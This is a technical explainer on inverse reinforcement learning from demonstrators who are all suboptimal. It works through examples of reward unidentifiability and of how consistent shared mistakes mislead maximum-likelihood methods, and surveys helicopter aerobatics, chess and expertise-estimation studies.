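# Inferring a reward from demonstrators who are all suboptimal

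## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and much of its appeal is practical. To program a robot to clean a garage, someone would have to decide how to weigh speed against cleanliness in every situation the robot might meet. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses this example to suggest that it could be more efficient to infer these trade-offs by watching a person clean. A reward also remains useful when conditions change, because one can compute a new plan from it, whereas a memorised routine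 may no longer apply.

People seldom demonstrate a task perfectly. Taxi drivers know their city well but still miss turns, misjudge traffic and fall back on habit. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) fitted a reward to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The paper describes such data as inherently noisy and imperfect. Probably none of the 25 was an expert in the strict sense, meaning a demonstrator whose behaviour is optimal. Can one still recover the reward when every demonstrator is suboptimal?

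### States, policies and occupancy

A state describes the situation completely enough to predict what each action will lead to. In the taxi study, each of over 300,000 road segments is a state, and the actions are the moves available at intersections. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for every action. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count less.

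A reduced version of the road network has two states, a side street and a main road, with two actions in each, stay and change. Every trip starts on the side street. Staying on the main road earns 1 per step and everything else earns 0. The discount factor γ is 1/2, which is far too low for real driving but keeps the arithmetic short. A direct driver changes to the main road at once and stays there. A hesitant driver on the side street changes with probability 1/2 at each step, and also stays on the main road after reaching it.

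The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. For the direct driver, the first step has weight 1/2 and all later steps together have the other 1/2. For the hesitant driver, the side street's total share x satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)x, because a visit leads to another one half the time. So x is 2/3, and each of the two actions has a share of 1/3.

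| State and action | Reward | Occupancy, direct driver | Occupancy, hesitant driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, stay | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Side street, change | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Main road, stay | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Main road, change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its occupancy. This is because the expected discounted total is a sum over time, which can be regrouped by state-action pair. Each reward r(s, a) then appears once, multiplied by the discounted number of visits to its pair, which is d(s, a) up to the factor 1 − γ. The direct driver's return is 1/2 and the hesitant driver's is 1/3.

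No policy can achieve a return above 1/2 here, because nobody can reach the main road before the second step. The suboptimality gap is the best achievable return minus the return of the policy in question, so the hesitant driver's gap is 1/6. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way, as the maximum of r·d′ over all achievable occupancies d′, minus r·d. The gap depends on the reward as well as the policy, so the hesitant driver loses 1/6 under this reward but may lose nothing under another.

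### Why behaviour never fixes one reward

Even an observer who watched the direct driver forever and knew the driver to be optimal could not rule out a reward equal to some constant c everywhere. Occupancies sum to one, so under this reward every policy earns exactly c, every gap is zero, and every policy is optimal, including the direct driver's. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching the same agent in further environments never rules out the constant reward. They add that an agent who cares about nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal, so a method guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would have to misread the agent with a goal.

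Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal either. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. A convention can remove both ambiguities by excluding constant rewards and rescaling all others to run from 0 to 1.

Reward shaping is harder to dismiss. Attach an arbitrary number Φ(s), a potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

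r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment. In the two-road example, set Φ to 4 on the side street and 0 on the main road. Staying on the side street now earns 2, changing there earns 4, staying on the main road still earns 1, and changing there costs 2. Someone reading these numbers would think that the side street was the better place to be. Yet the direct driver's return is now 5/2 and the hesitant driver's is 7/3, and the gap is 1/6 as before. Every credit of 4 for being on the side street cancels against a discounted charge on the step that led there. Only the credit for the starting state is left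 over, and all drivers receive it.

However, the cancellation depends on the map. Suppose roadworks swap the exits of the side street, so that the turn leads back into it and going straight on leads to the main road. Under the original reward, the best policy is to go straight on. Under the shaped reward, a driver does better by taking the turn forever and collecting 4 each time. The two rewards lead to opposite choices on the new roads, even though no amount of watching could tell them apart on the old ones. This weakens the claim that a reward carries over to new conditions.

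Observing behaviour in different environments can also help. Amin and Singh show that a learner who can choose the transitions freely can identify any non-constant reward, up to scale and an added constant, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) obtain a related result for demonstrators who choose with a particular kind of randomness. Observing them act on the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough. Both results require the demonstrator to follow the assumed rule of behaviour exactly, whether that rule is optimality or a known form of randomness.

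### Constraints and likelihoods

Researchers have dealt with this ambiguity in two main ways. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Their condition, for rewards that depend on the state alone, is that for every action a

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a holds those under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives each state's long-run value when the demonstrator follows the policy. Multiplying it on the left by P_π − P_a gives, for each current state, the expected value of the next state under the policy minus its expected value under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when this difference is non-negative for every state and every action a.

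These conditions are linear in the reward, so the rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat sides, which can be searched by linear programming. Later papers call this region the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations and the assumptions about the demonstrators. In the two-road example, let w and x be the rewards of staying and changing on the side street, and y and z the rewards of staying and changing on the main road. The direct driver is optimal exactly when w ≤ (x + y)/2 and z ≤ (3y − x)/2. The original reward, the shaped one and every constant reward all satisfy both inequalities.

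To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell looked for the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, they also penalised large rewards, which pushes the rewards of most states towards zero. Both criteria are sensible tie-breakers, but they do not come from the observed behaviour.

The method has a more serious weakness when the demonstrator is imperfect. The hesitant driver, for example, both stays and changes on the side street. Both actions can be optimal only if they tie, which requires w = (x + y)/2. Under the true reward, w is 0 and (x + y)/2 is 1/2, so assuming optimality excludes the true reward from the set. Allowing the driver a gap of up to 1/6 would include it again, which is the idea behind giving each demonstrator a tolerance. Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important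 open problem.

The other approach builds the mistakes into a probability model. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s, and Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. This is the Boltzmann model, which Vroman traces, as a description of human decisions, to the work of Duncan Luce in 1959. The inverse temperature β stands for skill. On the side street, changing at once is worth a discounted total of 1, and staying for one step first is worth 1/2. At β = 0 the driver changes half the time, at β = 2 about 73% of the time, and at β = 10 more than 99%.

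Such a formula gives the probability of the recorded choices under each candidate reward. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the single reward that makes those choices most probable. Ramachandran and Amir instead multiply the likelihood by a prior over rewards to get a posterior distribution, which weights each reward by how well it fits the choices and how plausible it was beforehand. They motivate this with a four-state problem in which at least three quite different rewards, each high at a different state, explain the same policy. They also found that if the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards close to zero.

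Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single choices, so that a route's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch, the route model gives each a probability of 1/3, whereas the choice-by-choice model gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, merely because of where the roads fork.

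Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and fit a weight to each count by maximum likelihood. At the best fit, the model's expected counts equal the drivers' own. They take this as a guarantee that the learner performs as well as the drivers, whatever the drivers' true weights were. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest roads. This is good evidence that the weights predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, but it does not settle whether they also describe what the drivers wanted.

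A reward that fits the behaviour well is easy to find. Economists use the same choice rule in dynamic discrete choice models, except that their Q assumes the demonstrator will keep choosing in the same noisy way. For this version, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logarithm of the demonstrator's own choice probabilities is a reward that always fits perfectly. This reward is higher for actions the demonstrator takes more often, and it can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, however bad the policy is. They also note that we cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature by observing behaviour. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a careless driver with strong preferences looks the same as a careful one with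 weak preferences.

The Boltzmann model removes some of the ambiguity. Under this model, a constant reward implies that people choose at random, so it is ruled out once they visibly do not, but the ambiguity from shaping remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by shaping and by shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. If the demonstrator is always optimal, a wider class of rewards is indistinguishable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous problems, where rewards may also differ freely on events that never occur. A noisy demonstrator can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how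 much reward it loses. This holds only if mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, at the rate the formula assumes.

Bayesian reward inference also assumes that the demonstrators' errors follow the Boltzmann formula. It has the advantage of keeping several possible rewards under consideration, whereas a single estimate keeps only one. But it still uses the formula to weight each reward, so if the demonstrators err in some other pattern, more data can concentrate the posterior on the wrong rewards.

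### How a whole group can be imperfect

Much therefore depends on the kind of mistake the demonstrators make. If all the drivers in a fleet want the same thing and occasionally miss a turn, each miss unrelated to the last, their errors scatter around the best route and average out over enough trips. The Boltzmann model describes almost exactly this situation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the formula from a person who adds a private random bonus, drawn independently at every step, to the value of each action and then picks the action with the largest sum. In an early test close to this case, Ramachandran and Amir simulated agents that had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the optimal policy. Their method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's did. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, another Bayesian study,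 also reports accurate estimates of preferences from an agent whose policy was suboptimal for those preferences.

Skill can also be uneven. Suppose a city has twenty shortcuts and twenty drivers, each of whom knows a different one. At each shortcut, one driver turns in and nineteen drive past. The traces therefore contain the right choice at every shortcut, but only from one driver in twenty. Averaging does not help, because the majority is wrong at every shortcut, and a method that infers value from frequency will undervalue all twenty. Kim and colleagues use demonstrators like these in their experiments, each competent with a single portal in a grid or a single arithmetic tool.

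Or everyone may make the same error. Suppose that a bridge has reopened and none of the drivers knows. Nobody crosses it, and a thousand more drivers with the same belief would add no crossings. A reward that makes crossing unpleasant fits these drivers exactly as well as it fits drivers who dislike the bridge, so an observer can't tell the two apart from the traces and would have to find out what the drivers believed. Ramachandran and Amir tested a milder version of this problem, with an agent that maximised its reward over only a limited number of steps. Their method again did better than Ng and Russell's, but they had set the agent's horizon only slightly too short, so its error was probably small.

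## A two-action example in which the likelihood picks the wrong reward

Consistent mistakes can mislead a maximum-likelihood method even in a problem with one state and two actions. Kim and colleagues use such a problem to prove a general result about maximum-entropy methods. The actions are a1 and a2, and a1 is truly better. A careful demonstrator plays a1 90% of the time and a2 10% of the time, while m careless demonstrators always play a2. The example works the same way whatever the reason for their mistake, such as misinformation or a bad habit.

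Nothing a demonstrator does changes the next choice, so the only thing to infer is the difference between the two rewards:

Δ = r(a1) − r(a2)

Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, which keeps Δ between −1 and 1. A positive Δ means that a1 is better, a negative Δ means that a2 is better, and Δ = 0 is the constant reward. With two actions, the Boltzmann model says that a demonstrator plays a1 with probability

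σ(βΔ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The value of all later rounds is the same after either action, so it cancels. The maximum-entropy model, in which the demonstrator expects to keep choosing noisily, therefore gives the same formula here as the version that assumes optimal play afterwards.

### Solving for the estimate

Set β = 1 for everyone and give each demonstrator equal weight. The log-likelihood, per choice recorded from each demonstrator, is

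L(Δ) = 0.9 log σ(Δ) + (0.1 + m) log σ(−Δ)

because σ(−Δ) is the probability of a2. Its slope is 0.9 − (1 + m)σ(Δ), which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.9/(1 + m). Solving for Δ gives

Δ = log(0.9 / (0.1 + m))

If this value falls outside the permitted range, the estimate is the nearest endpoint, since the log-likelihood has a single peak.

| Careless demonstrators (m) | Share of a1 among all choices | Value from the formula | Estimate of Δ |
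|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 45% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 22.5% | −1.24 | −1 |
| 10 | 8.2% | −2.42 | −1 |

One careless demonstrator reverses the sign of the estimate, and three push it as far in the wrong direction as it can go. Replacing the careful demonstrator with a perfect one barely changes this. The formula then becomes Δ = log(1/m), so one careless demonstrator produces a tie and two produce an estimate of −0.69.

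Recording more choices from the same people makes the likelihood favor the wrong reward more strongly. With m = 2, the estimate is −0.85, while its mirror image, +0.85, ranks the actions correctly. After ten choices each, the demonstrators have played a1 9 times and a2 21 times, a record about 26,000 times more probable under the wrong reward than under the right one. After twenty choices each, the factor is about 680 million, and a Bayesian who gave the two rewards equal prior probability would be practically certain of the wrong one. Adding careful demonstrators would help, but at equal β, five are needed to balance every four careless ones.

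### Matching frequencies

When a demonstrator plays a1, the log-likelihood of that choice is r(a1) − log(exp r(a1) + exp r(a2)). Its derivative with respect to r(a1) is 1 minus the predicted probability of a1. When a demonstrator plays a2, the derivative is minus that probability. Summed over all choices, the derivative is the number of times demonstrators played a1 minus the predicted number, so the likelihood peaks where the two are equal. If a1 makes up 30% of the choices, the fitted reward must give a1 a probability of 30%, and under the Boltzmann formula this means that r(a1) is lower than r(a2).

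*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves the same result for problems with many states, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log-likelihood equals the total reward collected minus a "soft" value of the starting state, a smoothed maximum over everything the demonstrator could have done. Its slope with respect to each weight is again an observed count minus a predicted count, with later steps discounted. If every state-action pair has its own weight, matching the counts means matching the demonstrators' pooled occupancy.

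Pooling is harmless if everyone behaves alike, but in the example with m = 2, the total is the same as if all three demonstrators played a1 30% of the time. With one β for everyone, the likelihood depends only on this total, so it is the same for three mildly wrong demonstrators as for one good one and two very bad ones. The fitted model predicts 30% for each demonstrator, which is far from what any of them does. Checking the fit for each demonstrator separately would therefore reveal a problem, but not which demonstrator to trust.

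Giving each demonstrator a separate inverse temperature β changes the weights, but the shared reward still has to match a weighted average of everybody's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) derives the slope for this case. Each demonstrator contributes the difference between observed and predicted counts, multiplied by that demonstrator's β.

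They also show that a learner trained by the standard method on pooled data, with equally many trajectories from each demonstrator, earns exactly the average of what the demonstrators earn. Ziebart and colleagues gave this guarantee for their taxi drivers, but it is a weak one when the demonstrators are bad. It also applies only to a learner that keeps choosing at random with the fitted probabilities. In the two-action example with m = 2, that learner plays a1 30% of the time and so earns as much as the average demonstrator. But people usually infer a reward to maximise it, and a program that maximises this one always plays a2, the wrong action, and earns only as much as the worst demonstrators.

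The same distortion appears in a larger problem. Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated demonstrators in a grid world where reaching any of three corners ends the journey. The demonstrators acted on distorted versions of the true reward, so they went to the top-left corner more often than it warranted. The standard maximum-entropy fit recovered part of the true reward but assigned too much reward to that corner.

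### The general proof

One objection to setting β = 1 for everyone is that demonstrators known to be unreliable should get a lower β. Kim and colleagues' proof allows for this. Suppose the careful demonstrator errs a fraction δ of the time, where δ can be as small as one likes. Each demonstrator has a tolerance, the declared upper bound on its suboptimality gap, which is δ for the careful demonstrator and 1 for each careless one. Both declarations are true, because if a1 is better by Δ, the careful demonstrator loses δΔ and a careless one loses Δ. No gap can exceed 1 with these rewards, so a tolerance of 1 is the weakest possible declaration and amounts to a warning that the demonstrator may be worthless.

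Now choose any rule that turns a tolerance into a positive β, and apply it before fitting the reward. Call the results β₁ for the careful demonstrator and β₂ for the careless ones. The log-likelihood becomes

L(Δ) = (1 − δ) log σ(β₁Δ) + δ log σ(−β₁Δ) + m log σ(−β₂Δ)

and its slope is

L′(Δ) = β₁[(1 − δ) − σ(β₁Δ)] − mβ₂σ(β₂Δ)

The first term is the careful demonstrator's observed share of a1 minus the predicted share, weighted by β₁. The second is the same comparison for the careless demonstrators, whose observed share is zero.

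Pick an error C between 0 and 1. The aim is to show that, with enough careless demonstrators, the estimate of Δ is −C or lower. L is concave, so its slope can only fall as Δ increases. If the slope at Δ = −C is zero or negative, the peak cannot lie to the right of −C. At that point the square bracket is smaller than 1 − σ(−β₁C), which equals σ(β₁C). The slope is therefore negative whenever

m ≥ β₁σ(β₁C) / (β₂σ(−β₂C))

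The right-hand side is finite for any positive β₂, so enough careless demonstrators will always make the estimated reward favour a2 by at least C. Under this estimate, the truly optimal policy appears to lose at least C.

This happens even though the data include a demonstrator who is known to be nearly perfect. Kim and colleagues compare this result with their own method on the same data. Under any reward that satisfies all the declared tolerances, the truly optimal policy loses at most 3δ, however many careless demonstrators there are. They also prove that a method that learns from rankings fails in a similar way.

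In the proof, the rule for β is fixed before the number of careless demonstrators, m, is chosen. The result is therefore only that no fixed rule with positive β's is safe for every dataset. Someone who knew m in advance could pick a β₂ low enough to keep the careless demonstrators from reversing the answer.

### How many it takes

How low would β₂ have to be? At Δ = 0 both predicted shares are one half, and the slope is β₁(1/2 − δ) − mβ₂/2. The estimate turns negative once this slope does, which happens when

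m > (1 − 2δ)β₁/β₂

So the number needed is proportional to the ratio of the two β's. Suppose the careful demonstrator again errs 10% of the time and has β₁ = 10.

| β₂ of the careless demonstrators | The sign reverses when m exceeds | The proof guarantees an error of 0.5 from m = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 1,992 |
| 0 | never | never |

Setting β₂ = 0.01 means modeling the careless demonstrator's choices as almost random. Even if a1 had the largest possible advantage, Δ = 1, the probability of choosing it would be only 50.25%. Each careless choice is therefore very weak evidence about the reward. But the model treats the choices as independent, so their evidence adds up, and about 2,000 of them outweigh a demonstrator with a thousand times the β.

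How worrying this is depends on the application. A laboratory with one expert and twenty beginners could avoid the problem by choosing β₂ sensibly. But crowdsourced data, or traces from a whole city, could easily include 2,000 people with the same bad habit.

The example fails when β₂ = 0, because each careless choice then has probability 1/2 under every reward and doesn't affect the estimate. The careful demonstrator's choices alone give an estimate of log(9)/10, or about 0.22, which has the right sign. Kim and colleagues' version of the maximum-entropy method excludes this case by requiring β to be above zero. Beliaev and Pedarsani's model permits it, but someone has to know which demonstrators should have β = 0. Fitting the β's together with the reward would assign the zero to the careful demonstrator, because a reward that favours a2 can fit the unanimous group perfectly, leaving only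 the careful demonstrator's choices to be treated as random.

### Demonstrators who prefer the worse action

A lower β describes the careless demonstrators poorly. If a1 is the better action, a β of zero means that they choose at random, and any positive β means that they play a1 more than half the time. They never play it, so no permitted β predicts their choices better than a coin toss would. The model allows for random mistakes, but these demonstrators make the same mistake every time, so the model can make their behaviour likely only by reversing the reward.

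Maximum likelihood ranks the two actions correctly whenever every demonstrator plays the better action, a1, more than half the time. Every term in the slope at Δ = 0 is then positive, so no group size or choice of positive β's can make the estimate negative. For example, if each careless demonstrator plays a1 51% of the time, a million of them would pull the estimate towards zero, but it would stay positive. If they instead play a1 49% of the time, and β = 1 for everyone, the estimate turns negative once there are more than 40 of them, which ranks the actions wrongly even though these demonstrators are almost as good as those in the first case.

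This is compatible with the good results that likelihood methods have had. Vroman reports that maximum likelihood identifies rewards quickly from optimal or near-optimal behaviour, and in a two-action problem any such demonstrator chooses the better action more than half the time. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the Boltzmann model is substantially more robust to wrong behavioural assumptions than the optimality model, which tolerates no error. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a wrong value of β does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. But the Boltzmann model is not robust to behaviour that may favour worse actions over better ones, which is how the careless demonstrators behave.

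Those theorems concern a single demonstrator, for whom β affects only the scale of the reward. In a group, β also determines how much weight each person gets, so a wrong value can seriously distort the inferred reward if some members are outside the tolerated class. In problems with more than one state, the maximum-entropy model can itself give a worse action the higher probability, because it favours actions that keep many options open. But this exception depends on the layout of the problem, and it doesn't help the model account for a person who is simply wrong.

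One could allow β to be negative. A negative β describes someone who prefers worse actions, and it fits the careless demonstrators well. With β = 1 for the careful demonstrator and −1 for two careless ones, each play of a2 by a careless demonstrator becomes evidence for a1, and the estimate rises to its maximum of 1. But someone has to supply the signs, because reversing the sign of Δ and of every β leaves all the products βΔ, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. The data fit equally well whether a1 is better and the majority prefers the worse action, or a2 is better and the supposedly careful demonstrator does.

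Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. Behaviour alone does not determine how to divide a policy into a reward and a way of planning for it, and observing the same agent in more environments does not help. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because it cannot separate the true division from others that would lead to very bad decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A Boltzmann model with positive β's includes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what is good for them, but it is false for most of the demonstrators in the two-action example.

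A small amount of outside information may be enough to replace it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that each demonstrator's record mixes state-action pairs from one optimal policy and one shared suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions. The suboptimal policy can be consistently wrong. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, and the method uses its predictions to estimate the proportions and the probability that each pair came from the optimal policy. In the two-action example, the model would fit equally well with the careful demonstrator 90% optimal and the careless ones 0% optimal, or with the careful one 10% optimal and the careless ones 100% optimal. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a few of the labels, and reverse all the labels if most of those checked are wrong. They used five such queries in their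 main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

In their hardest test, six simulated demonstrators controlled robots, and only 5% to 15% of each one's data came from the optimal policy. On a four-legged robot called Ant, their method reached an average return of 5,932, compared with 1,473 for copying the pooled data directly and 5,542 for an imitation method that received only the optimal data. On the other three robots, their method fell short of that imitation method but did far better than copying. The two-action example fails because it combines maximising a likelihood with a model in which nobody systematically prefers the worse action. Maximising a likelihood does not cause the failure by itself, since their method also maximises one, that of the demonstrators' identities, when it trains its classifier.

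However, the experiment favours the method, because Pan and colleagues built the data by mixing two policies, exactly as their model assumes. The method also needs the demonstrators to differ in skill. If all of them had the same proportion of optimal data, knowing which demonstrator took an action would give no information about whether it was good.

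## Helicopter flights and mixed-skill teams: where likelihood methods work

When demonstrators make different mistakes, a likelihood method can recover something better than any of them managed. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) at Stanford used one to teach aerobatics to a radio-controlled helicopter about 1.35 metres long. Their pilot was an expert, but none of his recorded flights was perfect. They noticed that repeated attempts tend to go wrong in different ways, and reasoned that the attempts together might show the flight he was trying to make.

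### One intended flight behind several imperfect ones

Averaging the recordings second by second would not work. The pilot flies faster on some attempts than on others, so ten seconds in, one recording may show the helicopter upside down and another may show it upright again. The average of the two could be a motion that no helicopter can perform. Coates and colleagues instead assume a hidden intended flight z, which lists the helicopter's state and the control inputs at each step, and they relate it to the recordings y by two equations:

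zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + noise

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + noise

In the first equation, the intended flight roughly follows a crude physics model f. In the second, moment j of a recording is a noisy copy of moment τ(j) of the intended flight. τ advances by one, two or three steps between consecutive recorded moments, so a recording can run slower or faster than the intended flight. Two steps is the normal pace because the intended flight has twice as many steps as the average recording.

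Nobody knows the intended flight or the timing, but either would be fairly easy to estimate if the other were known. The algorithm therefore alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at the timing of each recording.
2. Hold the timing fixed and estimate the intended flight with a Kalman smoother, a standard method that combines the recordings with the physics model and gives less weight to whichever is noisier. Use the result to update the estimated size of each kind of noise.
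3. Hold the intended flight fixed and re-time each recording to match it as closely as possible. Speech recognition programs use the same technique, dynamic time warping, to align a word spoken quickly with the same word spoken slowly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, aim to make the recordings as probable as possible. They acknowledge that the re-timing step only approximates this aim and comes with no guarantee, though it worked very well in their experiments. If the algorithm chose the single best flight and the noise levels together, it could make the likelihood infinite by choosing a flight that followed the crude physics model exactly and setting that model's noise to zero. To avoid this, they average over all possible intended flights when they estimate the noise. A similar problem arises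 when a method estimates demonstrators' skill.

Two additions to the model deal with errors that simple noise describes badly. During a series of flips, the helicopter drifts slowly away from its starting point, so its position errors at neighbouring moments are related. The model therefore gives each recording its own drift, which varies randomly around zero. The researchers also added some of the pilot's knowledge as data, for example that a good flip stays in one place and that a loop lies in a vertical plane.

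For each manoeuvre, the pilot flew about ten demonstrations and the researchers picked about five good ones. A controller then tried to follow the flight path inferred from them. On rolls in place, the standard deviation of its position was about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the group's previous controller, which followed a hand-written path. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. Hand-written paths for this manoeuvre had failed repeatedly, but the inferred one worked on the first attempt. In a complete airshow, the typical position error fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75 metres after the researchers refined the physics model with data from the autonomous flights, without improving the estimate of what the pilot intended. The inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, although nobody had programmed in a requirement that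 loops be round. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had.

These were the first autonomous loops and tic-tocs, and they are probably the best early evidence that a likelihood method can outperform its demonstrator. However, the method recovers only a path, and the researchers supplied the rest of the reward by penalising departures from it. We can't tell from this result how the pilot would trade smoothness against height, or what he would do in a space too small for the loop.

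It also depends on errors cancelling when the flights are averaged. Suppose that at some point in a loop, each flight misses the intended height by an independent error of about 1 metre. The average of five flights misses by about 0.45 metres, and the average of twenty by about 0.22. But if the pilot always flies 1 metre too low at that point, averaging more flights won't remove the error. The physics model wouldn't correct it either, since a helicopter can fly a slightly low loop. Correcting it would take outside knowledge, such as the advice to flip in one place.

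### Majorities of imperfect players

When demonstrators choose between separate actions, taking the most common choice plays the same role as averaging. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. A maximum-likelihood fit reproduces the mixture of moves these players make. If every player is equally represented in every position, a program that picks moves at random from this mixture cannot outperform the best player. But a program that always plays the most probable move follows the majority, which can play better than any individual player.

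Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 in this way. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its data. They explain that the other two networks succeeded because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

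The same reasoning applies to rewards, since maximising a reward fitted to pooled one-step choices also means following the majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that the majority can beat every individual when each demonstrator is perfect in one area and chooses at random elsewhere. In the earlier example, twenty drivers each know one of twenty shortcuts. If the nineteen who don't know a particular shortcut turned in or drove past at random, the correct choice would have a share of 1/20 + 19/40, or 52.5%, and would narrowly win. Because they all drive past, its share is 5%. The drivers know equally little in both cases, but the majority is wrong only when those who don't know the shortcut all make the same default choice.

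### Estimating skill along with behaviour

A narrow majority is a fragile basis for learning, and pooling also discards the information about who did what. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use that information in a method called ILEED. They assume that demonstrator i, in state s, follows the optimal policy π* with probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise picks one of the |A| available actions at random:

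Pᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

ILEED fits the optimal policy and each demonstrator's skill ρ together by maximum likelihood. A demonstrator's skill can vary by state, depending on which abilities the state requires and which the demonstrator has.

The worked example for ILEED has three states, three actions and two demonstrators. In the first state, the optimal policy chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One demonstrator follows it exactly. The other has a skill of 1/7 and chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the third state, the demonstrators swap roles. Copying the pooled data gives the best action a probability of only 0.6 in both states, with an average log-likelihood of −0.865. ILEED recovers the correct 0.8 and also fits the data better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.807.

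The answer is not always unique, because a policy of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 could also result from less skilled people noisily following a more decisive policy. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the fit identifies the true policy if the required abilities are known and overlap between states in a suitable way.

In one simulated test, a character had to avoid moving obstacles. One of ten demonstrators acted well 99% of the time and the other nine only 1% of the time, and all of them acted at random otherwise. ILEED earned a reward of 0.91 and direct copying earned 0.18. The poor demonstrators explain only part of that gap, because copying reached just 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were good. Another test combined three tasks in sequence, with one specialist for each task who acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best specialist scored 0.44.

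The gains were smaller with human data. Six people of varying proficiency steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across different mixtures of their data, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest copying method. The two tied at 78% when they used everyone's data. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by skill without seeing their ratings.

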